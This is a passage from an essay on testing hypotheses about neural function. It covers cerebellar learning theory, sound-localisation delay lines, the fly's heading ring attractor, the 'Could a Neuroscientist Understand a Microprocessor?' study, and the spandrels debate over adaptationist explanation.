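If the climbing fibre signals errors, the active synapses onto the Purkinje cell should weaken. Purkinje cells inhibit the neurons they contact. Suppose one fires too much and holds back a movement the animal needs, and this error makes the climbing fibre fire. If the active synapses weaken, the Purkinje cell fires less, the error shrinks and the climbing fibre falls silent. Strengthening them would make the Purkinje cell fire more and increase the error. Strengthening could work if the climbing fibre signalled something else, such as a command to learn this response,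 which is closer to what Marr had in mind. Marr and Albus therefore agreed on the device but disagreed about whether these synapses strengthen or weaken, which an experiment could test.

They also agreed on a reason for the huge number of granule cells. Write the Purkinje cell's response as

y = Σ wᵢxᵢ

where wᵢ is the strength of a synapse and xᵢ is 1 if its parallel fibre is active and 0 if not. When the climbing fibre fires during pattern A, each active synapse weakens by a small amount ε. The response to A falls by ε times the number of fibres active in A. The response to another pattern, B, falls by ε times the number of fibres that A and B share.

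If each pattern activates a random 1 percent of 200,000 fibres, two patterns share about 20 of their 2,000 active fibres. Learning about A then changes the response to B only about a hundredth as much as it changes the response to A. If each pattern activated half the fibres, two patterns would share 50,000 of their 100,000, and learning one would badly disturb the response to the other. Spreading the mossy-fibre signals over many granule cells, with few active at a time, reduces this interference.

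The evidence soon favoured Albus's prediction that the synapses weaken. Peter Gilbert and Thomas Thach, in "Purkinje Cell Activity during Motor Learning" (1977), recorded from monkeys that held a handle against a load. When the experimenters changed the load, climbing fibre input to some Purkinje cells increased. The ordinary firing of those cells then dropped and stayed lower as the monkeys adapted to the new load.

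Masao Ito, Masaki Sakurai and Pavich Tongroach tested the synapses more directly in 1982. In rabbits, they stimulated a nerve from the balance organs, which supplies mossy fibres, 20 times a second while stimulating the source of the climbing fibres 4 times a second, for 25 seconds at a time. Afterwards the Purkinje cells responded less to that nerve. They recovered in about ten minutes, but a slower depression usually followed and lasted an hour. The cells responded as before to the corresponding nerve from the other ear, which had not been paired with the climbing fibres, so general fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Stimulating the climbing fibres while applying glutamate, the transmitter that parallel fibres release, also made the cells less sensitive to glutamate, which showed that at least part of the change was in the Purkinje cell itself.

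Showing that the weakening happens doesn't show that animals learn by it. In "Reevaluating the Role of LTD in Cerebellar Motor Learning" (2011), Martijn Schonewille and colleagues studied three lines of mutant mice in which the usual methods failed to produce long-term depression (LTD), the lasting form of the weakening. The mice still learned normally. They adapted the reflex that steadies the eyes during head turns, learned to blink at a signal before a puff of air, and improved at walking over a ladder.

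The 2011 mice don't refute the theory, though they seemed to be strong evidence against it, because their synapses may have weakened in the living brain. Kazuhiko Yamaguchi, Shigeyoshi Itohara and Ito re-examined two of the three lines in 2016 and found that somewhat stronger or longer stimulation did weaken the synapses in slices of these animals' brains. In 2018 Wataru Kakegawa and colleagues used light to stop Purkinje cells from withdrawing glutamate receptors from their synapses. This blocked the depression and impaired learning of an eye-movement reflex. Kakegawa's result is stronger evidence because the light acts at a chosen moment, which leaves the animal little time to compensate.

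The weakening of synapses cannot be the whole mechanism, however. Parallel-fibre synapses can also strengthen, which a learning device needs in order to unlearn. Fredrik Johansson and colleagues (2014) trained Purkinje cells in ferrets by pairing a steady train of parallel-fibre stimulation with a later climbing-fibre signal. The cells learned to pause hundreds of milliseconds into the train, at about the time the climbing-fibre signal was due. Uniformly weaker synapses would lower firing throughout the train, so the cell seems to contain a timing mechanism that neither Marr nor Albus proposed.

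The wiring is also less random than Marr and Albus's theories assumed. Tri Nguyen and colleagues mapped part of the mouse cerebellum with an electron microscope in "Structured Cerebellar Connectivity Supports Resilient Pattern Separation" (2023). Granule cells shared more inputs than chance would produce. In the team's simulations, this overlap protected the signals from noise and only slightly reduced the circuit's capacity to separate patterns. This explanation keeps pattern separation, the purpose Marr and Albus proposed for granule cells, but adds reliability as a second, competing purpose.

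### Finding a sound by its delay

A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. For a roughly spherical head of radius r, the difference is

delay = (r / v)(θ + sin θ)

where v is the speed of sound and θ is the angle from straight ahead, in radians. Take a human head with a radius of 8.75 centimetres, sound travelling at 343 metres a second, and a source 30 degrees to the right. The first factor is 255 microseconds, and the second is 0.524 + 0.5, or 1.024. The sound therefore arrives at the left ear about 261 microseconds late. A nerve impulse lasts around a thousand microseconds, so a brain that uses this delay must measure something much shorter than its own signals.

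In "A Place Theory of Sound Localization" (1948), the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress suggested how the brain could locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. He imagined a row of neurons that fire most when impulses from both ears arrive together. The fibres from the two ears run along the row in opposite directions, so each neuron has its own combination of path lengths. For a sound 30 degrees to the right, the most active neuron is the one whose path from the right ear takes 261 microseconds longer than its path from the left. If impulses travelled at 5 metres a second, that delay would require an extra 1.3 millimetres of fibre. The position of the most active neuron indicates the direction of the sound, without any neuron having to measure time.

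Jeffress had little anatomical evidence. Forty years later, in "Axonal Delay Lines for Time Measurement in the Owl's Brainstem" (1988), Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi reported very nearly his arrangement in the barn owl, which can catch mice in total darkness. Fibres carrying signals from one ear enter the top of a part of the brainstem called the nucleus laminaris, and fibres from the other ear enter the bottom. Carr and Konishi recorded from the fibres at different depths and found that signals arrived later the farther they had travelled through the nucleus. The delays changed in an orderly way, over a range comparable to that of the delays between the ears produced by the owl's head, roughly 200 microseconds to either side.

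The owl's brainstem might not have fit Jeffress's scheme. The fibres could have entered from the same side, or the delays could have been out of order or far too short. But the brainstem matched a circuit that Jeffress had designed to perform a task, which is good reason to think that this structure performs that task.

In "A Neural Code for Low-Frequency Sound Localization in Mammals" (2001), David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer challenged many researchers' long-held assumption that mammals used the same arrangement. They recorded from guinea pigs and found that a neuron's preferred delay depended on the pitch it responded to best, and was typically about an eighth of one cycle at that pitch. At 500 hertz, one cycle lasts 2,000 microseconds, so the preferred delay is about 250 microseconds. A small rodent's head can't produce a delay that long. In a gerbil, the maximum is about 130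 microseconds.

In Jeffress's scheme, such a neuron would be useless because it responds most strongly to a delay that never occurs. But its firing rate is still informative, because delays between zero and the largest that the head can produce fall on the steep slope of its response curve, where a small change in delay alters the rate most. The animal could compare the total activity of two broad groups of these neurons, one on each side of the brain. As a sound moves to the right, one group fires more and the other less.

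To find out how gerbils shift the peaks so far out, Antje Brand, Benedikt Grothe and colleagues blocked inhibition to the neurons that first compare signals from the two ears ("Precise Inhibition Is Essential for Microsecond Interaural Time Difference Coding", 2002). The preferred delays moved back towards zero. They concluded that precisely timed inhibition sets the delay, which Jeffress had attributed to the length of the fibres. Tom Franken and colleagues (2015) recorded from inside the same type of neuron in living gerbils and could not explain their results by the timing of inhibition. They found that a neuron's own electrical properties, together with the inputs it has just received, produce part of the delay. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, and some defend a version of delay lines in cats, where fibres from the opposite ear differ in length across the row.

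Nicol Harper and McAlpine offered a reason for both arrangements in "Optimal Neural Population Coding of an Auditory Spatial Cue" (2004). They calculated which set of preferred delays would let an animal measure the natural range of delays most accurately. For large heads or high-pitched sounds, the best solution is to spread neurons across the whole range. For small heads or low-pitched sounds, it is to have two groups with preferred delays outside the range. They calculated that the best arrangement for a human changes from two groups to an even spread at about 400 hertz. The owl has a small head but uses unusually high frequencies for this task, several thousand hertz, so the spread that Jeffress proposed is best for it. This fits Marr's view that the same problem can have more than one solution, and here the animal's head and hearing help determine which is best.

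### A ring that tracks the fly's heading

Some neurons in a rat's brain fire when the animal faces one particular direction, wherever it is in the room. James Ranck discovered these head-direction cells in 1984. In the dark, they continue to fire for the same directions for a while, so the animal must be keeping track of its own turns.

In the mid-1990s, several theorists worked out what kind of network could do this. William Skaggs, James Knierim and colleagues (1995) described one in "A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction", and Kechen Zhang (1996) analysed the mathematics. The neurons can be pictured in a ring, each at the position of its preferred heading. Each neuron excites those with similar preferred headings and inhibits those with different ones. The activity then settles into a single bump, which persists in the same position when the input stops. The position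 of the bump is the animal's estimate of its heading.

To update the estimate, something must push the bump round when the animal turns. Suppose that the connection between two neurons depends on the angle Δ between their headings as cos Δ, minus some general inhibition. The input that the bump sends back to the ring is then strongest at its own centre. Now add a small lopsided component, γ sin Δ. For small γ,

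cos Δ + γ sin Δ ≈ cos(Δ − γ)

so the strongest input falls slightly ahead of the bump. With γ at 0.1 radians, it is about 6 degrees ahead, and the bump moves that way. Reversing the sign of γ moves it back. Skaggs and colleagues proposed that two extra sets of neurons supply the lopsided input. One set would be active in left turns and the other in right turns, and each would connect to the ring with an offset in its own direction.

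The ring was a way to draw the connections between the neurons, which didn't have to be arranged in a circle in the brain. In mammals they aren't. But the fly's brain has a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman, in "Neural Dynamics for Landmark Orientation and Angular Path Integration" (2015), imaged activity there while a fly with its head fixed walked on a ball surrounded by a display. A single bump of activity moved round the doughnut as the fly turned. When there were landmarks, the bump followed them. In the dark it followed the fly's own turns, though it gradually drifted, and it persisted when the fly stood still.

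That result fits a ring network, but it would also fit a simpler arrangement in which the ellipsoid body merely displays a heading computed elsewhere in the brain. Sung Soo Kim, Hervé Rouault and colleagues tested the simpler explanation in "Ring Attractor Dynamics in the *Drosophila* Central Brain" (2017). They used light to switch on neurons on a part of the ring away from the bump. If the neurons only received a heading from elsewhere, the old bump should have survived or returned as soon as the light went off. Instead, a strong enough artificial bump extinguished the original, then remained and moved naturally after the light went off. A network behaves this way if its neurons excite their neighbours and inhibit the rest. The experiment rules out a passive display, though other regions may still help to maintain the bump.

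Researchers also found the predicted turning neurons. In 2017, Jonathan Green and colleagues and Daniel Turner-Evans and colleagues described a type of neuron that connects the ellipsoid body with the protocerebral bridge. Neurons on the two sides of the bridge send their signals back to the ring with shifts in opposite directions, and the two sides are unequally active when the fly turns. When Green and colleagues silenced these neurons, the bump tracked turns poorly in the dark. When they stimulated the neurons, the bump moved in the predicted way. The theorists had described these offset connections twenty years earlier, while thinking about rats.

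Researchers have since been able to check the wiring synapse by synapse. Brad Hulse, Hannah Haberkern and colleagues (2021) traced the heading circuit in a connectome, a map of neurons and their synapses, covering much of one fly's central brain. They found the loops that could sustain the bump and the offset connections that could move it. They also found more cell types and more routes for excitation and inhibition than the 1990s models contained. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of another fly's whole brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons, so researchers can now look for the same circuit in a second animal.

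The connectome also made an old theoretical problem more acute. Models with a smooth ring use a great many neurons, and theorists expected the bump in a small ring to stick at a few preferred positions. The fly has only a few dozen of the main heading neurons. In "Maintaining and Updating Accurate Internal Representations of Continuous Variables with a Handful of Neurons" (2024), Marcella Noorman and colleagues found that the fly's bump moves more smoothly than this would suggest. They proved that a very small ring can hold a bump at any angle if its connections have exactly the right strengths, but it is more sensitive to noise and to errors in those strengths. Nobody yet knows how a growing fly would tune its connections so precisely.

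The evidence for a ring in mammals is less direct. Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) showed that the joint activity of head-direction cells in mice traces out a ring, even during some stages of sleep, when the senses provide little guidance. The theory predicts this pattern of activity, but researchers have not mapped the connections that produce it.

### Why these guesses could be tested

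Each of these guesses assigns the neurons a narrow task. The guess that the climbing fibre reports an error predicts which way a synapse should change, which a broader guess such as "the cerebellum helps with movement" could not do. Barlow's broad claim that relays save impulses became easier to test when Laughlin applied it to one type of cell and one kind of signal.

The experimenters could also measure each system's input and the output it should produce. For the fly, these were contrast and voltage, and later turning and the position of the bump. For the owl, they were the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and the other, and the sound's direction. The cerebellum is a partial exception, because mossy fibres carry many kinds of signals and the region seems to contribute to more than movement. Tests of Marr and Albus's theory have therefore concentrated on reflexes such as the one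 that steadies the eyes, in which an experimenter knows how far the head turned and how far the eyes should have moved to compensate.

Finally, each guess led to a prediction that could have been wrong, and some were. Marr predicted that synapses in the cerebellum would strengthen during learning, but Ito found that they weaken. Jeffress's row of delay lines implied that neurons would prefer delays within the range an animal's head can produce, but McAlpine found many that preferred delays outside it. These results contradicted claims about how the neurons carry out the proposed functions, but not the functions themselves. The cerebellum could still be a learning device, and guinea pigs still locate sounds by the delay between their ears.

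## Can complete data replace a hypothesis about function?

Laughlin and Jeffress each guessed at a function before the decisive data existed. Perhaps they needed to guess only because neuroscientists could record so little. If researchers could trace every connection in a brain and record every cell, good statistical methods might be enough to reveal what each part does.

A brain is a poor place to test this, because nobody knows the right answer. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, the computer scientist Eric Jonas writes that neuroscientists can't test their methods of analysis without data they don't yet have, and can't tell whether the data will be useful without tested methods. So Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods on a computer chip, which engineers understand completely.

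### Feathers and a broken radio

Marr doubted that anyone could understand the brain by studying only its parts. In a passage that Pillow (2024) quotes, he compared explaining perception through neurons alone to "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". He meant that feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. Likewise, recordings show how cells in the retina respond, but explaining why they respond that way takes a theory of what the eye must compute. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, point out that bats fly without feathers. An expert on feathers could therefore be badly wrong about what flight requires. But someone who knew aerodynamics and had never examined a feather couldn't explain how a bird flies either.

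In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik made a similar complaint about his own field. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on how cells kill themselves, the subject he studied, yet they seemed to understand it less and less. His mathematics teacher had once advised him to test a method on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio. It had about a hundred components, and they would know only that it was supposed to play music.

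The biologists get a large supply of identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. By chance, a postdoc finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which the field names the Most Important Component. Then a graduate student discovers a graphite object, the Really Important Component, and shows that the radio can play without the first one. Two camps argue over which object matters until somebody finds a switch that determines which one the radio needs.

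A reader who knows about radios can settle the argument. The extendable object is an aerial, and the graphite one is presumably a second aerial for a different waveband, with the switch selecting the waveband. The biologists' experiments were sound, but none of them had considered that either object might be an aerial.

Lazebnik himself blamed the language biologists use. Engineers draw circuits in standard symbols with quantities attached, so they can recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen, while biologists draw arrows between the proteins they study. He also thought that removing parts would do little to help fix a radio that was merely out of tune, since neither how the parts look nor how they connect would reveal the fault. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) took up his call for precision and proposed a formal definition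 of successful reverse engineering, based on interventions in a circuit.

Brown (2014) retold Lazebnik's story for neuroscientists in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. In Brown's version, an engineer understands a radio once she has traced its components and drawn the circuit diagram. Jonas and Kording began with a complete diagram of a device with far more parts.

### A chip with three behaviours

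The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's video game console. The Visual6502 group dissolved the packaging in hot acid, photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its wiring. They found 3,510 transistors, which are switches in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two. The reconstruction was accurate enough to run video games in simulation, and it gave Jonas and Kording the voltage of every wire and the state of every transistor at every moment.

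Even these data relied on some knowledge of function. The group could not photograph one layer of the chip, so they inferred another 1,018 transistors from the layout of the circuit. Each of these holds a wire at high voltage until another transistor pulls it low. Someone who didn't know how such logic gates work would have had no reason to add them.

Jonas and Kording chose three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and the joystick hardware had not been reconstructed. Each behaviour was therefore the chip starting a game and running it without player input for ten seconds of simulated time.

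Jonas and Kording also said in advance that a good explanation would be the one computer science students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. Registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit combines them. This unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would lead anyone towards this description.

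Jonas and Kording started with the wiring. They had an algorithm that sorts the elements of a circuit into types by their connections, and they had already run it on the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. It put transistors that store information in one group. Two other groups acted mostly as inverters, which turn a high voltage into a low one and the reverse, and another controlled the transfer of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. The groups matched real differences in what the transistors did, even though the chip has only one physical type of transistor. But the algorithm produced only the groups, and Jonas and Kording could say what each one did only because they already knew the circuit.

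### The Donkey Kong transistor

Next, Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damage to 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off. A researcher who found such a pattern in a brain might conclude that some parts were specific to one behavior, as if the chip had transistors for Donkey Kong or Space Invaders.

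Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple operations that any program can use. An adder is a good example. A one-bit adder receives two binary digits, a and b, and a carry, c, from the column to its right. It produces

sum digit = 1 if an odd number of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0

carry = 1 if at least two of a, b and c are 1, otherwise 0

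Several one-bit adders in a row can add longer numbers. In binary, 9 + 8 is 1001 + 1000, which equals 10001, or 17. Suppose a damaged transistor keeps the carry out of the fourth column at 0. The chip will then output 1 for 9 + 8. It will still get 5 + 2 right, because that sum carries nothing out of the fourth column.

If Donkey Kong happens to add 9 + 8 while it starts up, and the other two games add only smaller numbers, the damage will stop only Donkey Kong. The transistor does the same job in all three games, but the programs use different numbers. Someone who knows that the transistor belongs to an adder can also predict which other programs will fail, while the label "Donkey Kong transistor" doesn't help predict whether a fourth game will.

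The label is also wrong about the chip's history. The chip went on sale in 1975, six years before Donkey Kong, so its designers cannot have included a part for that game. The transistor does have a causal role, in Cummins's sense, in starting Donkey Kong. But Jonas and Kording chose that capacity because the game was available, not because of how the chip is organised.

The more common results are hardly more informative. Damaging a transistor is probably about as likely to stop all three games if the transistor belongs to the instruction decoder as if it belongs to an adder. The middle ratio in the odds formula is then close to 1, so the experimenter learns little about which of the two the transistor belongs to.

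The method of damage also makes the results harder to interpret. Jonas and Kording forced transistors to stay on, which is closer to constant stimulation than to a lesion. Some transistors connect a register to wires that other parts of the chip share. If one of these is stuck on, a game that never uses the register might still crash, because the constant connection interferes with everything else on those wires. Researchers who ablate part of an artificial network similarly have to choose what to replace it with.

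### Patterns in the recordings

Neuroscientists often ask what a neuron responds to, so Jonas and Kording did the same for transistors. They treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted the rate of these switches against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors gave clear curves like those neuroscientists publish. But Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they displayed was directly connected with brightness. The curves probably arose because the chip did different work at different stages of the game, and the screen happened to differ too. Among 3,510 transistors, a few will vary with almost any quantity. Laughlin's curve was better evidence because he derived its shape without using the cell's responses.

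"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" also examines whether transistors switched together. In a sample of 64, most pairs were nearly uncorrelated, which suggests that the transistors act independently. But a model that assumed independence greatly underestimated how often many of them switched at once. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and frequent joint activity in real neurons. An adder shows one way that looking only at pairs can mislead. When it adds two binary digits, a and b, with no carry coming in, the sum digit is 1 exactly when a and b differ. If a and b are random, the sum digit is uncorrelated with either of them, although the two together determine it. One of the fibres in Barlow's imaginary relay behaved the same way.

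When Jonas and Kording averaged activity over whole regions of the chip, they got signals much like those from electrodes in a brain, with different rhythms in different regions. The strength of the signals fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Some neuroscientists interpret this pattern as a sign that the brain organises itself close to a critical point between order and disorder, but nobody would say that about a 6502. The chip's rhythms are side effects of its computations, and Jonas and Kording learned little from them about where information was going.

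To trace the flow of information, they used Granger causality, which neuroscientists apply to signals from different brain regions. It compares two predictions of a signal y, one from its own past and one that adds the past of another signal x:

y(t) = Σ aₖ y(t−k) + error

y(t) = Σ aₖ′ y(t−k) + Σ bₖ x(t−k) + error

A signal x is said to "Granger-cause" a signal y if the past of both signals predicts y reliably better than the past of y alone. The version that Jonas and Kording used also accounts for activity in the other regions. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the instruction decoder influences the status bits. But it also indicated an exchange between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in the game Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Perhaps Pitfall rarely used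 that path while starting up, in which case the missing arrow reflected how the game ran. A neuroscientist with the same kind of diagram of a brain could not tell which arrows to trust. Jonas and Kording had even helped the method by placing their five "electrodes" over circuits whose functions they knew.

Finally, they analysed all 3,510 transistors at once. They arranged the activity in a large table X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each time step, and looked for two much smaller tables whose product came close to it:

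X ≈ WH

The matrix H contains a few patterns over time, and the matrix W records how strongly each transistor follows each pattern. Neither contains negative numbers. Jonas and Kording used six patterns because six gave the most interpretable results. They compared these patterns with 25 known signals in the chip. One matched the clock that paces the chip's operations, another matched the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

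This was the most successful of the analyses, and these signals matter to how the chip works. But Jonas and Kording recognised the patterns only because they could compare them with the list of 25 signals.

### Is the chip too unlike a brain?

Critics replied that the methods were made for brains. A reader on Slashdot quoted Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning specialist in France, as saying that the 6502 is about as different from a brain as it could be. Scientific American's *Is Neuroscience Limited by Tools or Ideas?* notes that a conventional computer separates its processor from its memory and relies on precise components, and that nobody expects a brain to work that way. It also argues that the methods have succeeded when researchers treated the brain as a processor of signals and images, and that their findings about primate vision now support a large machine-vision industry.

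Jonas and Kording accept that readers should be careful about generalising from chips to brains, but they answer that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one kind of transistor where a brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can change anything in it. This is a good answer for lesions and for correlations with the screen, since a neuron can also be active at the same time as something unrelated. It is weaker for regional averages, which are more informative if neighbouring cells do similar work, as they do in some parts of the brain. In the successful work on vision, researchers had good hypotheses as well as good methods. Barlow and Laughlin had an idea of what the early visual system needed to do with an image.

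The games were also a poor choice of behaviour, as Jonas and Kording admit. All three involve fetching instructions, moving numbers and drawing pictures, so they can't separate one operation from another. They write that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been performing the same mathematical operation at every step. If it did nothing but add, for example, damage to an adder would produce wrong totals, and the pattern of errors would show which column was at fault. Jonas and Kording doubt that neuroscientists can find an equally pure task for a brain, because even a simple behaviour involves attention, perception and movement. The reflexes that researchers used to test theories of the cerebellum probably come closest.

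Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* compares the chip with the brain of a larval zebrafish. Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues moved stripes beneath the fish to imitate a current, recorded from nearly all its neurons as it swam, and then destroyed small groups of neurons with a laser. The fish rarely failed outright. Losing some groups made them swim less vigorously, while losing an area that seemed important for swimming and posture made them swim more often. Such graded effects provide more information than whether a game starts. Jonas and Kording could have learned more from their lesions by recording how the picture changed, not just whether one appeared.

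Benster still doubts that lesions would reveal how a chip works, and prefers another of Vladimirov's methods, stimulating small groups of neurons to see which others respond. On a chip, an experimenter could set the inputs of a single transistor and watch its output, then do the same for a gate and then for an adder. The results would eventually describe every module. This could work. For example, an adder for two eight-digit binary numbers and a carry has 17 inputs, and a computer could try all 2¹⁷ (131,072) combinations.

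But she would have to know which transistors to test together. There are more than four thousand trillion ways to choose five out of 3,510, although the wiring diagram would rule out nearly all of them. She would also need to know what the voltages stand for. A gate whose output is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if a high voltage means 1, but "or" if a low voltage means 1. Her 131,072 results would not look like addition unless she guessed that eight of the wires represent the digits of one number, in a certain order. Benster recognizes this difficulty for brains, where nobody is sure what the modules are or whether they form a neat hierarchy.

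### Would it have been enough to know about adders?

Jonas and Kording thought that a better theory would have helped. They write that they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. They also say that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if somebody could come up with it, but they note that the number of possible models of the brain is enormous. People may eventually guess the right one if the brain is simple, but otherwise guessing and testing may never find it.

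Other writers have turned this suggestion into a firmer conclusion. Krakauer and colleagues use the experiment to argue that neuroscientists should usually analyse a behaviour carefully before studying the neurons behind it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) states that the study lacked "not data but a prior theory" of which structures do which jobs.

The experiment supports only part of that. Jonas and Kording had every connection and every voltage, but these were not enough to explain the chip, at least with the methods and three games they used. They never gave anyone the same data together with a theory, so their experiment does not show how much a theory would have helped. A fair test would give one group of analysts the simulated chip and a list of parts it might contain, give a second group only the chip, and compare how many modules each group identified. Communications of the ACM quoted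 Jonas as hoping to extend the analysis to much larger processors, where the same comparison would be possible.

Analysts with a list of likely parts could automate much of the work. If the list included the one-bit adder, for example, a program could search the wiring for small groups of gates that behave like one, then check whether neighbouring groups connect to form an adder for longer numbers. This search has a fair chance of working on a chip, because engineers build chips largely from standard components, but neuroscientists have no such list for the brain.

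It also matters whether the known function is that of the whole system or of the part being explained. Lazebnik's biologists knew that a radio plays music, but this didn't help them recognise its aerial. In some small animal circuits, researchers know both the wiring and what the circuit does but still can't explain every part. If anything, knowing that a 6502 processor runs video games makes a transistor specific to Donkey Kong seem plausible.

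The label "Donkey Kong transistor" is a hypothesis about function, and it agrees with the results from all three games. To refute it, someone would have to run a fourth game and find that the same damage stops that game too.

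## What if a part of the brain is for nothing, or for something else?

The "Donkey Kong transistor" had a function, but not the one its name suggests. Some parts of a brain may have no function and be only by-products of something else, like the sound of a heartbeat. Others may have a use today that is unrelated to how they arose. In either case, an analyst who assumes that every part is there for a reason can keep proposing reasons indefinitely.

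### The spandrels of San Marco

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, the evolutionary biologists Gould and Lewontin (1979) made this complaint about their own field. They began with the central dome of St Mark's in Venice, which stands on round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. (The proper name for this kind is pendentive, as Steadman points out in *the spandrels of san marco or rather the pendentives*.) Each of the four spaces holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water into the narrowing corner. The spaces exist because a round dome on four arches leaves four corners to fill. The mosaicists fitted their pictures to these spaces so well that a visitor could think the spaces were made for the pictures.

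Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often made the visitor's mistake. In their account, a biologist divides an organism into traits and then looks for the purpose of each, but a trait may not be a separate thing. The human chin, for example, results from the interaction of two growing regions of the jaw. Treating it as a unit leads to an account of its origin opposite to the one that most biologists favoured by 1979.

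If a trait seems badly designed for its purpose, biologists call it a compromise with the needs of other traits, so good and bad designs both count as products of selection. If the proposed purpose turns out to be wrong, they look for another. For example, they first explained antlers and tusks as weapons against predators, and later as symbols of competition between males. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the newer explanations might all be right, but objected that the failure of one explanation hardly ever led biologists to consider that the part might have no purpose.

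Their clearest example is David Barash's study of bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the model and, less often, their mates. Later they did much less of both. Barash reasoned that a male has most to fear from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males may simply have recognised the dummy, and that Barash could have checked by showing other males the model for the first time after laying. When Eugene Morton and colleagues repeated the study with a related species, the males never attacked their mates. Morton's team suggested that females might be scarcer in this species, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another. With that explanation, both results counted as consistent with evolutionary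 theory.

Biologists also confuse a part's present use with the reason it exists. A museum label in Boston called the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* a puzzle and suggested that they helped the animal stand up. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the animal used them for something, but its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs. Biologists can test that idea by measuring how the sizes of body parts change together.

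Gould and Lewontin listed other alternatives to explaining every trait by natural selection. Chance can spread a gene through a population. Sponges and corals often suit the currents around them because the water shaped them as they grew. Two populations of snails can evolve the same squat, white shell by different routes, and only history explains the difference. Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that the paper attacked the idea that selection explains everything about the form of organisms, and was not an attempt to "trash" natural selection.

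A by-product explanation also needs evidence, and the paper gives an example. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher studied a pattern of slanting lines and chevrons that recurs in the shells of many molluscs. In some clams the pattern is a colouring that no other animal can see, because the clam lives buried or its shell is covered by an opaque skin. In one species the chevrons help the animal blend in with the branches it lives on, and they vary much less between individuals than the hidden patterns do. One would expect this if selection keeps a pattern uniform only when it is useful, so high variability is some evidence that a pattern is a by-product.

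Gould and Lewontin also retell Francis Galton's story of showing his fingerprint laboratory to the philosopher Herbert Spencer. Spencer advised him to start from the purpose of the ridges, which he said was to protect the openings of the sweat glands in the valleys between them. Galton replied that the glands open along the crests. The anecdote is meant to embarrass people who reason from purposes, but Spencer's guess, unlike the bluebird stories, was precise enough for one anatomical fact to refute it.

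### Can biology do without purposes?

Dennett replied at length in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), arguing that reasoning about what things are for is central to biology and that nobody can study an organ for long without it. Even the claim that a part is a by-product depends on such reasoning, since a biologist has to know what else was possible, and what would have worked better, before calling something a constraint.

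Dennett also disputed the example. A builder can support a dome on arches in other ways, for instance with squinches, which are small arches or brackets across the corners. So somebody chose the smooth triangles, called pendentives, and Dennett thought it was because the church needed surfaces for mosaics. He is right that the triangles were not inevitable, but his explanation of the choice is another plausible story. Byzantine builders had used pendentives for centuries, and the builders of St Mark's may have been following custom.

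The biologist Ernst Mayr had argued in "How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?" (1983) that biologists should try the possible purposes of a feature first and turn to chance only when these fail, because nobody can prove directly that a feature arose by chance. This rule is reasonable if the list of purposes is short, but biologists never get to the end of a long one. Seilacher's clams show that they can look for signs of a by-product from the start.

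The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a different objection in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), a reply to Pinker's *How the Mind Works*. He asked readers to imagine that Darwin had been completely wrong about the origin of species. The heart would still be for pumping blood, he argued, so psychologists can study what the mind's parts do without knowing anything about selection.

Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005), agrees that functions can be identified without mentioning selection. He thinks this keeps Darwin's theory from being circular, because selection then explains something that biologists can recognise independently. But he also thinks selection rules out some functions. It should not produce a part that serves the good of the species, or one, such as an innate ability to read, that would be useful only in an environment the species did not evolve in. He also accepts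 that some traits are by-products, and counts music and religion among them.

Fodor is right on the narrower point that claims about causal roles don't depend on evolutionary history. Harvey worked out the circulation of the blood more than two centuries before Darwin published, and Jeffress designed his delay lines by thinking about sound and nerve fibres, not evolution. Pinker is right about selected functions, and evolution can affect which ones a psychologist considers. Fodor held, for instance, that the function of cognition is to arrive at true beliefs. Pinker answers that finding the truth takes time and energy, and that people also hold beliefs to show loyalty to their allies, so selection might favour beliefs that are useful but false.

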